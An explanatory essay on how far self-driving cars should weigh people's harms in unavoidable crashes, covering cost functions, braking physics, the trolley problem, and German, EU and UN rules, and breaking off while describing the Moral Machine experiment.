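# How much moral discretion embodied AI systems should have in emergencies

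## What moral discretion means in a machine that acts

A machine's moral discretion is its freedom to decide for itself, in the moment, how much weight to give each person's risk or harm. The question of how much discretion to allow comes up wherever software controls something that can injure people, such as a car, a robot, an aircraft or a medical system. Such a machine can usually avoid hurting anyone, but in a dilemma every available action harms or endangers someone. Its designers can let it weigh the harms on the spot, or they can fix its response in advance so that it doesn't weigh people at all.

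Human drivers face dilemmas too, but people expect little of them. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, describes a driver who is startled by a small animal, veers into oncoming traffic and kills a family. A prosecutor probably won't charge that driver, because a split-second reaction involves no forethought or malice. Programmers of self-driving cars don't have that excuse. They work at a desk with no emergency in progress, so Lin argues that they have a duty to do better than a surprised human would. In an interview on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he calls making these decisions in advance "pre-scripting the accident".

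The script also runs in every car of the same design. Two American cases from 2026 show the scale, though neither involved a dilemma. In June, a recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). In November, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

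### Four ways to settle an emergency choice

A pedestrian steps off the kerb in a town street, too close for a self-driving car to stop, while a cyclist rides alongside the car. The car can brake in its lane and probably hit the pedestrian, or it can brake and swerve, which will probably spare the pedestrian but endanger the cyclist.

A fixed rule, such as "brake and stay in lane", settles in advance what the machine will do, without weighing the people involved. Under that rule, the car hits the pedestrian at whatever speed remains after braking, and the cyclist is unharmed. The engineers who wrote the rule, or the regulator who required it, made the choice. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, comes close to such a rule. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, lists its conditions for steering around an obstacle: the manoeuvre must be at least as safe as braking for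 everyone concerned, it must not cause a collision with another road user, and it must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. These conditions rule out swerving when a cyclist is in the way. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, thinks braking should be the default in all such cases.

A cost function is the formula by which a planner scores possible movements; the car takes the movement with the lowest score. A simple one adds up the risk to each person nearby:

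cost = Σ (weight × probability of harm × severity of harm)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking in lane puts a risk of 0.40 on the pedestrian and none on the cyclist, while steering puts 0.10 on the pedestrian and 0.25 on the cyclist. If both people have equal weight, the total risk is 0.40 for braking and 0.35 for steering, so the car steers towards the cyclist. If the designers give the cyclist a weight of 1.3, perhaps because the cyclist did nothing to create the danger, the weighted risk of steering rises to 0.425 and the car stays in its lane. The car's choice changes at a weight of 1.2. Real planners are similarly sensitive. Maurer and Gerdes warn in *Autonomes Fahren* that small changes in how designers define a vehicle's goals can produce very different behaviour.

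The people who set the weights and decided what the formula should count made this choice. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) summarises one planner that scores paths on total risk, protection of the worst-off person, equal treatment, responsibility for the danger and a bound on personal risk. The precision of these scores can mislead, because a laser scanner provides only rough information about who is near the car. *Autonomes Fahren* questions the value of detailed outcome calculations when the objects are uncertain.

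A learned trade-off is a weighting of harms that a system infers from data, such as survey answers, human behaviour or training examples, rather than one a designer wrote down. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes training crash behaviour by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people indicate which outcomes they prefer and training moves the system towards those preferences. In the street scene, the car would do roughly what its raters had favoured in similar cases, which may be hard to predict. The raters made that choice, along with the people who picked the raters and the cases. Designers still have a large say, because they choose between a utilitarian version of the proposal, which minimises casualties, and a Kantian one, which forbids using a person as a mere means. They also have to decide which preferences count. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous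 Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) describes surveys in which people wanted other people's cars to minimise overall harm but their own car to protect its occupants.

Escalation means handing the decision to a human, such as a remote supervisor or a clinician. The street scene leaves no time for this. A typical accident calls for a reaction within one or two seconds, but Lin cites simulator experiments in which distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the situation. A car at 50 km/h travels more than half a kilometre in that time. Shaw and Schneble propose in *Advance Car-Crash Planning* that humans and cars decide jointly, partly because humans lack the processing capacity to decide alone. In a case this fast, humans could only contribute before the trip.

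A system that escalates a decision needs something to do while it waits, or if nobody answers. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. Its fallback is usually a minimal risk manoeuvre, which automatically brings the vehicle to a safe stop, called the minimal risk condition. Someone has to write this fallback in advance and decide what counts as safe.

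All of these machines act on choices that people made earlier, so a machine's discretion depends on how much those choices leave undecided until the emergency. A braking rule leaves almost nothing undecided. A cost function leaves the manoeuvre undecided but fixes how harm to one person is weighed against harm to another. If that weighting is learned, even the builders may not know what it is.

### Trade-offs that nobody wrote down

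A car's software can contain a moral trade-off that no one on the design team ever stated. One example is the confidence threshold at which the car brakes for a possible pedestrian. If it brakes hard at 30 per cent confidence, it will sometimes stop for a plastic bag and put the people in the car behind at risk. If it waits for 90 per cent, it will brake later for real pedestrians. An engineer may choose the threshold to give passengers a smoother ride, but the choice still divides risk between pedestrians and the people in the car behind.

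Weights can do this as well. Lin observes that a car built to protect its own occupants should collide with the lightest object it can, which in a choice between an adult and a child means the child. An instruction to "minimise the force on the cabin" could therefore have the same effect as "prefer to hit children", which nobody would write into a specification. A formula that minimises injury to others would choose to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet over one without, because the first is more likely to survive, and so would penalise the person who took care.

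Training data and sensors add differences in treatment that are harder to see. Hölzer traces unequal treatment to three levels of the technology. Sensors have more trouble detecting small bodies, which puts children at a disadvantage. Data sets may contain too few examples of some groups. And if developers test only average performance, without separate results by body size or skin tone, they may never discover the inequality. Better engineering can reduce some of these effects but not remove them, so someone has to decide how much inequality is acceptable. A fixed braking rule has the same problem, because the car has to detect a person before it can brake for one.

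### What fast braking settles

How often a car faces a choice like the one in the street depends heavily on how quickly it reacts. Stopping distance has two parts, the distance covered before the brakes act and the distance covered while braking:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a pedestrian 15 m ahead, and it can brake at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car travels 2.8 m before braking and 12.1 m while braking, so it stops after about 14.8 m, just short of the pedestrian. With a delay of one second, it travels 13.9 m before the brakes act and hits the pedestrian at about 48 km/h. The table applies the same formula under different conditions.

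| Speed | Distance to pedestrian | Deceleration | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 8 m/s² | 0.2 s | stops after 14.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 8 m/s² | 0.3 s | hits at 16 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 8 m/s² | 0.7 s | hits at 37 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 8 m/s² | 1.0 s | hits at 48 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 5 m/s² (wet road) | 0.2 s | hits at 30 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 15 m | 8 m/s² | 0.2 s | hits at 51 km/h |
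| 50 km/h | 8 m (steps out from behind a van) | 8 m/s² | 0.2 s | hits at 38 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 8 m (steps out from behind a van) | 8 m/s² | 0.2 s | stops after 6.0 m |

The delays are realistic. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) gives 0.7 seconds as the time a human needs to sense a braking event and respond. *REACT* (2025), a research collision-warning system, responded in 35 to 50 milliseconds, though the brakes need additional time to act. The gain is large because impact speed strongly affects the risk of death. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) cites crash research in which a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

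A machine that reacts quickly can stop in many cases where a slower driver would have to choose between the pedestrian and the cyclist. But the margin in the first row is under 20 cm, so a detection threshold that delays braking by an extra tenth of a second turns the stop into a collision. Wet roads, higher speeds and people hidden from view bring the choice back, however fast the computer is. What happens to the person behind the van depends mainly on the speed the car chose before anyone appeared.

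A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 resembled the case of the van. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a 9-year-old who crossed quickly between stopped vehicles into the path of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) on a dry road. The car braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries. A remote human became involved only after the crash, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the impact at under 6 mph and estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

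That comparison deserves some caution because the model is Waymo's own, and the benchmark driver described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) has a response time that users can adjust. The comparison also starts when the child appears, and a careful human might already have been going slower. NHTSA (2026) noted that it was school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) likewise did not treat the faster reaction as conclusive.

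Davnall argues that the car should brake in a straight line even when braking cannot prevent the collision. Tyres have limited grip, and steering and braking both use it. A car that swerves either brakes less, so that any collision happens at a higher speed, or exceeds the available grip and skids. Braking in lane also has a fairly predictable result, while a swerve could end almost anywhere, so in Davnall's view there is no real dilemma. On this argument, the fixed rule itself comes from weighing the risks once, in advance.

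The argument covers only crashes in which the car's own motion is the main danger, so it offers little guidance when a truck is coming at the car head-on. Lin also lists ordinary situations in which hard braking is the wrong move, such as when a tailgater is close behind or the car could steer around a small obstacle. A braking rule therefore looks like a good default for town streets but a weaker one where other vehicles are part of the danger.

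### The trolley problem, and judging a policy

Much of the debate about such cases draws on a thought experiment that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed from 1967 onwards. A runaway trolley is heading for five people on a track. A bystander can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think the bystander may do so. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, and most people think that is wrong, although the numbers are the same. Nyholm uses the term "trolley problem" for the puzzle of why it is permissible to kill one to save five by some methods and not by others. The puzzle has no agreed solution, and Hölzer points out that Thomson later gave up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley.

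Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, doubt that the trolley problem closely resembles the choices self-driving cars face. The bystander in the trolley problem knows exactly what each option will do, whereas a car's designer has only probabilities. The problem also sets aside legal and moral responsibility, which are immediate concerns after a real crash. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that fixation on the problem draws attention away from design choices that matter more. Nyholm reports a reply from the philosopher Geoff Keeling, who says that trolley cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, and help people clarify what they value. That seems a fair defence of using them to think about how much weight to give different moral considerations, but it is a poor reason to expect them to settle which manoeuvre a car should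 make.

The deeper difference is that a court judges one driver's act after the crash, when the victims and outcome are known, while a designer sets a policy beforehand for types of situation that will recur. Suppose the scene with the pedestrian and the cyclist comes up once in 10 million kilometres. Hardly any driver will ever meet it, but a fleet that covers 100 million kilometres a year will meet it about ten times a year and follow the same policy each time. A choice that seems forgivable when one frightened person makes it looks different when it is set in advance for every vehicle in the fleet.

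Lawyers draw a related distinction between justification and excuse. A justified act is lawful. An excused act is unlawful, but the law does not blame the person, given the pressure they were under. In 1951 the German jurist Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a crowded passenger train and kills three workers on a siding. Welzel held that the official was not culpable, but that does not mean the railway may write the diversion into its rulebook.

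An excuse depends on a particular person's state at a particular moment, so a designer with months to think cannot claim one. A crash policy can therefore be defended only by justifying it, a point to which the commission behind Germany's rules for automated driving gave great weight. If the system escalates the decision to a remote supervisor who has three seconds to decide, the supervisor is under the kind of pressure that excuses are meant for, even if the company that allowed only three seconds is not.

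## The German ethics rules and the laws that grew from them

The German commission that stressed the difference between justification and excuse first met on 30 September 2016. The federal transport minister had asked it for ethical guidelines on automated driving, and Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, led it. The other 13 members included lawyers, philosophers, technology experts, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC and the chairman of Germany's consumer organisations. The car industry also helped write the guidelines, as one member sat on Daimler's board of management and another headed research and development at Volkswagen.

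Five working groups prepared the material. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law at Würzburg, chaired the one on unavoidable harm. The full commission met five times, questioned outside experts in January 2017 and tried out experimental cars from several manufacturers. In June 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules and an account of the discussions behind them. It admitted that no car could yet predict the consequences of a crash as reliably as the textbook cases require, but it wanted to settle the limits early. The rules had no legal force, but parliament wrote parts of them into the Road Traffic Act in 2021, and the EU adopted a similar clause the following year.

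### Rules on avoiding and limiting harm

Rule 5 requires manufacturers to design cars so that critical situations, including dilemmas, do not arise. It lists means such as better sensors and brakes, warning signals for people at risk, "intelligent" roads, and limiting the cars to traffic they can control. The car should also drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Defensive driving matters most for someone like the pedestrian behind the van, but rule 5 contains no figures. A car that passes every parked van at 10 km/h satisfies the rule better than one that passes at 30 km/h, and someone still has to decide how much delay the extra safety is worth.

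Rule 7 covers dangers that remain despite technical precautions. Human life comes first, and the car must accept damage to animals or property if that can prevent injury to a person. A car may therefore scrape along a row of parked vehicles to miss a cyclist. Because the rule ranks kinds of harm, engineers can write it as a fixed order without comparing one person with another.

The commission knew that the ranking could go wrong. Hitting a road tanker or cutting off a large city's electricity counts as property damage, but the resulting oil spill or blackout may injure people. A system could avoid such mistakes only by forecasting the indirect effects of every collision, which nobody could yet build a system to do. The commission kept the simple rule because engineers could build it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases. This practical argument for a fixed rule would weaken if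 cars became much better at prediction.

Rule 8 covers choices between one life and another. The commission held that nobody can standardise these choices, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question, because they depend on the particular situation and on how the people in it behave. A technical system cannot replace a responsible driver with moral judgement.

This position draws on German criminal law. Section 34 of the Criminal Code justifies an emergency act if the interest it saves substantially outweighs the interest it harms. On the prevailing view, one life never outweighs another, and several lives do not outweigh one. Section 35 excuses people who break the law to avert a danger to themselves, a relative or someone else close to them. Neither section covers Hans Welzel's railway official, who kills three workers to save a trainload of strangers. Welzel argued for an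 excuse outside the statute, and many German legal scholars have followed him. The commission cites his article in its account of dilemmas, and rule 8 applies the same reasoning to drivers. Under rule 8, a driver who kills a person to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, and programmers cannot readily turn that judgment into a general instruction.

Rule 8 is weak because a car about to hit one of two people will do something anyway, and its software will determine what. The rule makes most sense as a warning against elaborate scoring of victims. Simply braking is the obvious fallback, although the rule doesn't specify one. It does recommend that an independent public agency collect the lessons of real crashes.

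Rule 9 forbids any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another (*Aufrechnung*), which means treating the death of some as justified by the rescue of others. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule. Those who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. This clearly protects a pedestrian on the pavement, but it is less certain whether it protects a cyclist in the next lane.

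Under rule 19, a car in an emergency must reach a "safe condition" without human help, so it cannot refer a decision to a person when it has only seconds to act. Rule 17 adds that the design should make an abrupt handover to the driver virtually unnecessary. The commission sensibly wanted countries to agree on what a safe condition is, since stopping is not always safe. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

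### Why the commission refused to offset lives

Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another but tolerates programming that reduces injuries, and the commission's attempt to reconcile the two starts from a judgment about hijacked aircraft. Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the armed forces to shoot down a passenger plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006. It held that the state would be using innocent passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save others, which would violate the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The court also rejected the argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, because the constitution protects a person's life no matter how short the time they have left.

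The Ethics Commission accepted that lawyers and philosophers dispute this position, citing the constitutional lawyer Josef Isensee and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, but thought that lawmakers should observe it. It then argued that crash software can differ from the plane case because nobody knows, when engineers write the software, who will be in the crash. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which seriously harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. Each person has reason to accept the vaccine because no one can tell who will be harmed. By the same reasoning, software that minimises the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced every road user's risk "in equal measure".

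A small calculation shows how demanding that condition is. Three people stand in a car's path and one stands to the side. The car cannot stop; it will kill the three if it stays in its lane and the one if it swerves. Let q be the share of such scenes in which a particular person is the one standing apart. That person's risk of death, given such a scene, is:

staying in lane: 1 − q

swerving: q

Someone who is equally likely to be in any of the four positions has q = 0.25, so a policy of swerving cuts their risk from 0.75 to 0.25. But someone who usually cycles alone might have q = 0.7, and for that person swerving raises the risk from 0.3 to 0.7. The policy saves two lives each time but fails the commission's test because it puts some people at greater risk. Taken literally, "in equal measure" is an even stricter requirement. People with q = 0.1 and q = 0.4 both gain from swerving, but one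 gains 0.8 and the other 0.2. Hardly any policy would meet that requirement, so the sensible reading is probably that everyone must gain something. Even applying that reading would require evidence about how different groups use the road.

The comparison with vaccination has another problem. A vaccine does not pick out the people it harms, whereas a car that steers at a lone cyclist does. The Aviation Security Act's power to shoot down hijacked planes was also a general rule, passed when nobody knew who would be aboard. Most citizens might as easily have been in the threatened building as in the aircraft. If not knowing the victims in advance were enough to make a policy acceptable, the court would have had less reason to strike that power down.

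A better distinction is between lowering a danger and moving it. Harder braking lowers the danger to the people in front of the car, usually with little risk to anyone else. A swerve moves the danger from people already exposed to someone who was not. The commission's firmest statements fit this distinction. It treats the killing of a person by an automated vehicle as wrong without exception, and it rejects any duty to die for others, even if that is the only way to save them.

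The commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question left is how many to save. For example, a car whose brakes fail on a steep street might have to hit either three people on the left or one on the right. It seemed reasonable to the commission to require the course that would kill the fewest people, but it recommended further study.

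Supporters of counting lives argue that it brings no safe bystander into the danger. Opponents reply that each of the four has a complete claim to life, and that adding up such claims is offsetting. The 2006 judgment gives the opponents some support, since the court protected passengers who were already doomed. But the state could have left the plane alone, whereas the car will hit somebody whatever it does. The judgment therefore does not decide the case of the failed brakes, and the commission was right to leave that case open.

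### What Parliament put into the Road Traffic Act

Section 1e governs vehicles that drive themselves without a driver in an approved operating area. It stands in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the Road Traffic Act, which Parliament last amended in May 2026. Under subsection 2, no. 2, the vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- (a) its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm;
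- (b) if harm to one of several different legally protected interests is unavoidable, it must take account of their importance, with human life as the highest priority;
- (c) if danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it must not provide for any further weighting by personal characteristics.

Letter (b) follows rule 7 and letter (c) follows part of rule 9. Parliament left the rest of rule 9 out of the subsection, which does not ban offsetting lives, protect people uninvolved in creating the risk, or mention how many people would be harmed. It also does not rank a car's occupants against people outside. Letter (c) alone would not stop a manufacturer from favouring its customers, because sitting in the car is hardly a personal characteristic. The constitution still overrides the Act, and the reasoning of the 2006 judgment could limit what a manufacturer may program, but section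 1e does not state that limit.

Letter (c) is also narrower than the commission's rule in two ways. First, it applies when lives are in danger, whereas rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents in general. If a car must break either a child's leg or an adult's, and neither could die, letter (c) does not clearly apply. Second, the phrase "provide for" may not cover a weighting that a system has learned. A designer who gives children a weight of 1.5 has plainly provided for a weighting, but a system trained on human driving might behave as if it had that weight although nobody put it there. The commission's rule 18 is clearer, since it bars self-learning systems that undermine the other rules. The purpose of letter (c) suggests that a learned weighting should count too, but its wording leaves room for argument.

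Nos. 3 to 5 deal with slower situations. Suppose a delivery lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid white line. No. 3 requires the car to bring itself into a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. Under no. 4, it then proposes a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) and sends data for judging the situation. The supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if the data are sufficient to judge it and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic safety.

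No. 5 requires the car to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, in traffic or outside it, the car must refuse and remain in or return to a minimal risk condition. The supervisor can therefore authorise the car to pass the lorry but cannot order it to drive at the people unloading it. The Act does not define how much risk counts as endangering someone. Nearly every movement of a car carries some risk, so the manufacturer has to choose a threshold, which determines how often the car refuses a manoeuvre.

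Oddly, the Act withholds discretion from the car mainly where the stakes are low. The car may not decide by itself to cross a white line at walking pace, which would rarely hurt anyone, but in a crash, with a second to act, it has to choose between people on its own, within the limits of letters (a) to (c). This makes practical sense, because the supervisor has time to look at a parked lorry but not at a child who has run into the road.

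### The EU clause and the problem of vulnerability

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Its Annex II requires the driving system to give the highest priority to protecting human life and, in an emergency, to brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to occupants and other road users. A car approved under the regulation must still meet section 1e(2) to operate without a driver in Germany.

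Three short points then deal with choices between people. Point 2.1.1.1 forbids weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, in almost the same words as the German Act. Point 2.1.1.2 adds that the system must not subordinate people outside the vehicle to people inside it. This closes a gap in the German Act, which does not stop cars from favouring their owners. However, the point does not forbid a car to rank its occupants below everyone else. Under point 2.1.2, the avoidance strategy "should" take account of the vulnerability of the road users involved.

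All three points still stand. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026, changed several definitions and the annex on compliance assessment but left Annex II unchanged. It also added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. These cap the speed at 30 km/h and require the system to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path. In car parks, EU law thus follows the logic of rule 5 by setting conditions under which the car should always be able to stop and no choice between victims should arise.

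On public roads, the duty to consider vulnerability is in tension with the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. How far they conflict depends largely on what vulnerability means. Annex II gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, and they are vulnerable because they have no metal shell around them, whatever their age or health. A planner that treats a collision with any pedestrian as more dangerous than one with a car's occupants is therefore weighting by how people are travelling rather than by their personal characteristics.

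Frailty is different. Suppose a car will hit either a 30-year-old or an 80-year-old at the same speed and with the same probability, and its injury model gives severities of 0.2 and 0.5 (invented numbers). The designers have given both people equal weight:

cost of hitting the 30-year-old = 1 × 0.2 = 0.2

cost of hitting the 80-year-old = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The planner chooses to hit the younger person every time. Its designers could say that they never weighted anyone by age and only estimated injuries accurately, but the 30-year-old would still be hit because of age. Height, gait or body size could have the same effect if the model used them to predict injury.

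A manufacturer can avoid this by using one injury curve for all pedestrians and another for all cyclists. The costs in the example would then be equal, and the car would choose based on another factor, such as the available braking distance. It would sometimes cause a worse injury than necessary. Using one curve per category is still probably the safer way to follow the EU regulation, which uses "shall" for the ban and only "should" for vulnerability. Even these categories do not fully exclude physical condition, because Annex II lists wheelchair users as a type of road user, and using a wheelchair usually reflects a person's physical condition.

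The rules still allow a car to slow down near children. If it passes a school at 20 km/h because children move unpredictably, it uses age to predict behaviour and reduces the danger without shifting it to an adult. Using age conflicts with the ban only when protecting one person means endangering another.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two instruments is a global technical regulation, which each participating country considers for its own law, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. No. 185 is not yet in force, because the formal notice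 of the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. More than a fifth of them would have to object to block it. Connected Automated Driving had expected the new rules to enter into force within about a month, in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The drafters relied more on general duties than on detailed instructions for a crash. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the January draft of the global regulation: if a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Severity could mean the number of deaths, the total of all injuries or the worst injury to any one person, and the manoeuvre that minimises one may not minimise the others. The manufacturer must show in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that its system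 poses no unreasonable risk. According to Connected Automated Driving, the standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. A fleet could meet that standard on average under many policies for choosing between victims.

The drafters continued to revise both texts until June, so the January sentence is better evidence of their approach than of the final wording. The minutes of a May meeting, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), record a late dispute over a proposal by the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and participants deferred the question to July. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal grouped children with animals because neither can be expected to respond predictably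 to traffic rules. This grouping, which concerns predictability rather than the value of a life, shows how easily age enters a safety analysis for good reasons.

### Three crashes under the four texts

The table shows what guidance each text gives for a car that cannot stop and has two paths left. The last column covers only the sentence Sidley quotes from the January draft.

| Choice | Ethics Commission | Road Traffic Act | EU regulation | UN draft |
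|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or pedestrian | spare the pedestrian | spare the pedestrian | spare the pedestrian | reduce severity |
| Child or adult | age must not count | age must not count if lives are at risk | age must not count if lives are at risk; vulnerability should | reduce severity |
| One person or three | no offsetting; general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable; no agreement if all are already in danger | reduce harm; nothing on numbers | minimise risks; nothing on numbers | reduce severity |

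The case of the dog is easy when the outcomes are certain. In practice the car is more likely to face a dog in its lane and a motorcyclist close behind, with, say, a 2 per cent chance that hard braking will injure the motorcyclist. Rule 7 ranks the motorcyclist above the dog, but it sets no level of risk below which the car should brake for the dog. If a car had to avoid even the smallest risk to a person, it could hardly ever protect an animal. Where no person can be hurt, the commission does put protecting a highly developed animal before avoiding simple property damage, so a car should dent a bollard to save the dog if nobody else is near.

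The German and EU texts forbid choosing between the child and the adult by age, and they give no other basis for choosing. If the child is in the lane and the adult is on the pavement, a car that brakes in a straight line hits the child. This complies with the ban because the result depends on where the two were standing. Many people would find it hard to accept, and some would want the car to protect the child, but the texts forbid that, at least when both lives are at stake.

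If a car must hit either one person or three, the answer depends on who was already in danger. If the three are in the lane and the one is on the pavement, steering onto the pavement sacrifices someone who had no part in the risk, which rule 9 forbids. The Road Traffic Act has no such clause, and its aim of reducing harm could even support steering towards the one. If the brakes have failed and all four are in the car's possible path, the commission left the case unresolved. The EU regulation imposes a duty to minimise risks to "vehicle occupants and other road users" but does not explain whether to add those risks together.

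### Whether the law should require the least harm

Critics of this approach can argue that a legislator who only forbids certain reasons leaves the choice to manufacturers. Buyers want their own cars to protect them, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to fill the gap in their customers' favour, and Section 1e does not clearly prevent this. On this view, Parliament should state the policy openly and require cars to minimise expected harm, counting each person equally. Most people would be safer under such a law, judged before they know where they will be in an emergency. Letter (a) of the Act already provides for harm reduction, so the change would only make explicit what that means when several people are at risk.

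Those who object on grounds of human dignity reply that such a law would authorise a machine to kill someone who was in no danger, on the grounds that their death is useful to others. The person on the pavement loses their life without having agreed to the exchange, and the benefit to three strangers does not compensate them. Defenders of this position accept that more people will sometimes die as a result, because they think the state may not treat anyone's life as a resource.

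The Ethics Commission also considered the people inside the car. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who must either steer towards children playing or go over the cliff. A human driver decides personally whether to accept the risk of death. In an automated car, a programmer has already decided for the occupant, and that is true even when the decision is ethically correct. The commission concluded that nobody has a duty to die for others merely because they are using a car. A law requiring the least harm would impose that duty whenever the children outnumbered the occupants.

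The dignity argument is strong against steering at bystanders and much weaker against policies that lower everyone's risk. It also gives little guidance when the brakes have failed and the car will hit someone whatever it does. A narrower clause could require the car to minimise total harm among the people already in danger but forbid it to transfer a serious danger to anyone else. Parliament would then have to define "serious" by saying how much additional risk a bystander must tolerate, because almost every steering movement shifts a little risk from one person to another, and a law that forbade all such shifts would forbid steering. This question arises far more often than the question of whom to kill.

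The objection that manufacturers are choosing in private is harder to answer. Under Rule 12, guidance on how to program these vehicles should be made public and reviewed by an independent body. If a manufacturer had to publish its policy for choosing between harming one person and harming three, citizens could at least see it and object.

### How anyone could check

Under Section 1e(4), a vehicle can get a German operating permit only if it meets the technical requirements and the manufacturer makes a binding declaration that it does. That declaration covers the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. Under the EU regulation, authorities must assess the requirements of Annex II, and the manufacturer supplies an information document. The document's headings include emergency operation, the choice of test scenarios and a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.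 No heading specifically covers how the system chooses between people.

An authority could test the ban by running pairs of simulated crashes that differ only in the age or size of one pedestrian. If the car's path changed, the authority would still have to find out why. The cause might be a forbidden weight, an injury model that uses body height, or a sensor that detects small people late. Engineers could look up the weights in a written cost function, but they would have to infer those of a learned planner from many such pairs.

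Investigators have less evidence after a real crash. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store data on accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. This data includes position, speed, acceleration, weather and software version, but does not expressly include the people the car detected or the paths it rejected. Without those records, an investigator could establish that the car swerved towards an adult but would struggle to show that it did so because of a child's age.

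## Crash policy learned from people's choices in the Moral Machine

German and EU law stop a car from choosing between victims by age or other personal characteristics, but they leave many of the remaining choices to manufacturers. One proposal is to let the public make those choices. The largest attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Some of the same researchers worked out how a car could use such answers to choose between victims, which would make its crash policy a learned trade-off.

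### What the experiment measured

Every scenario on the site involved a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Visitors saw one picture of the car staying on course and one of it swerving, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each outcome killed a different group of one to five characters. The 20 possible characters included a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

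A session consisted of 13 scenarios, in which the software randomly varied nine attributes. Six described the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Random variation let the researchers isolate one attribute by averaging over the others. For age, they calculated:

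effect = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if elderly)

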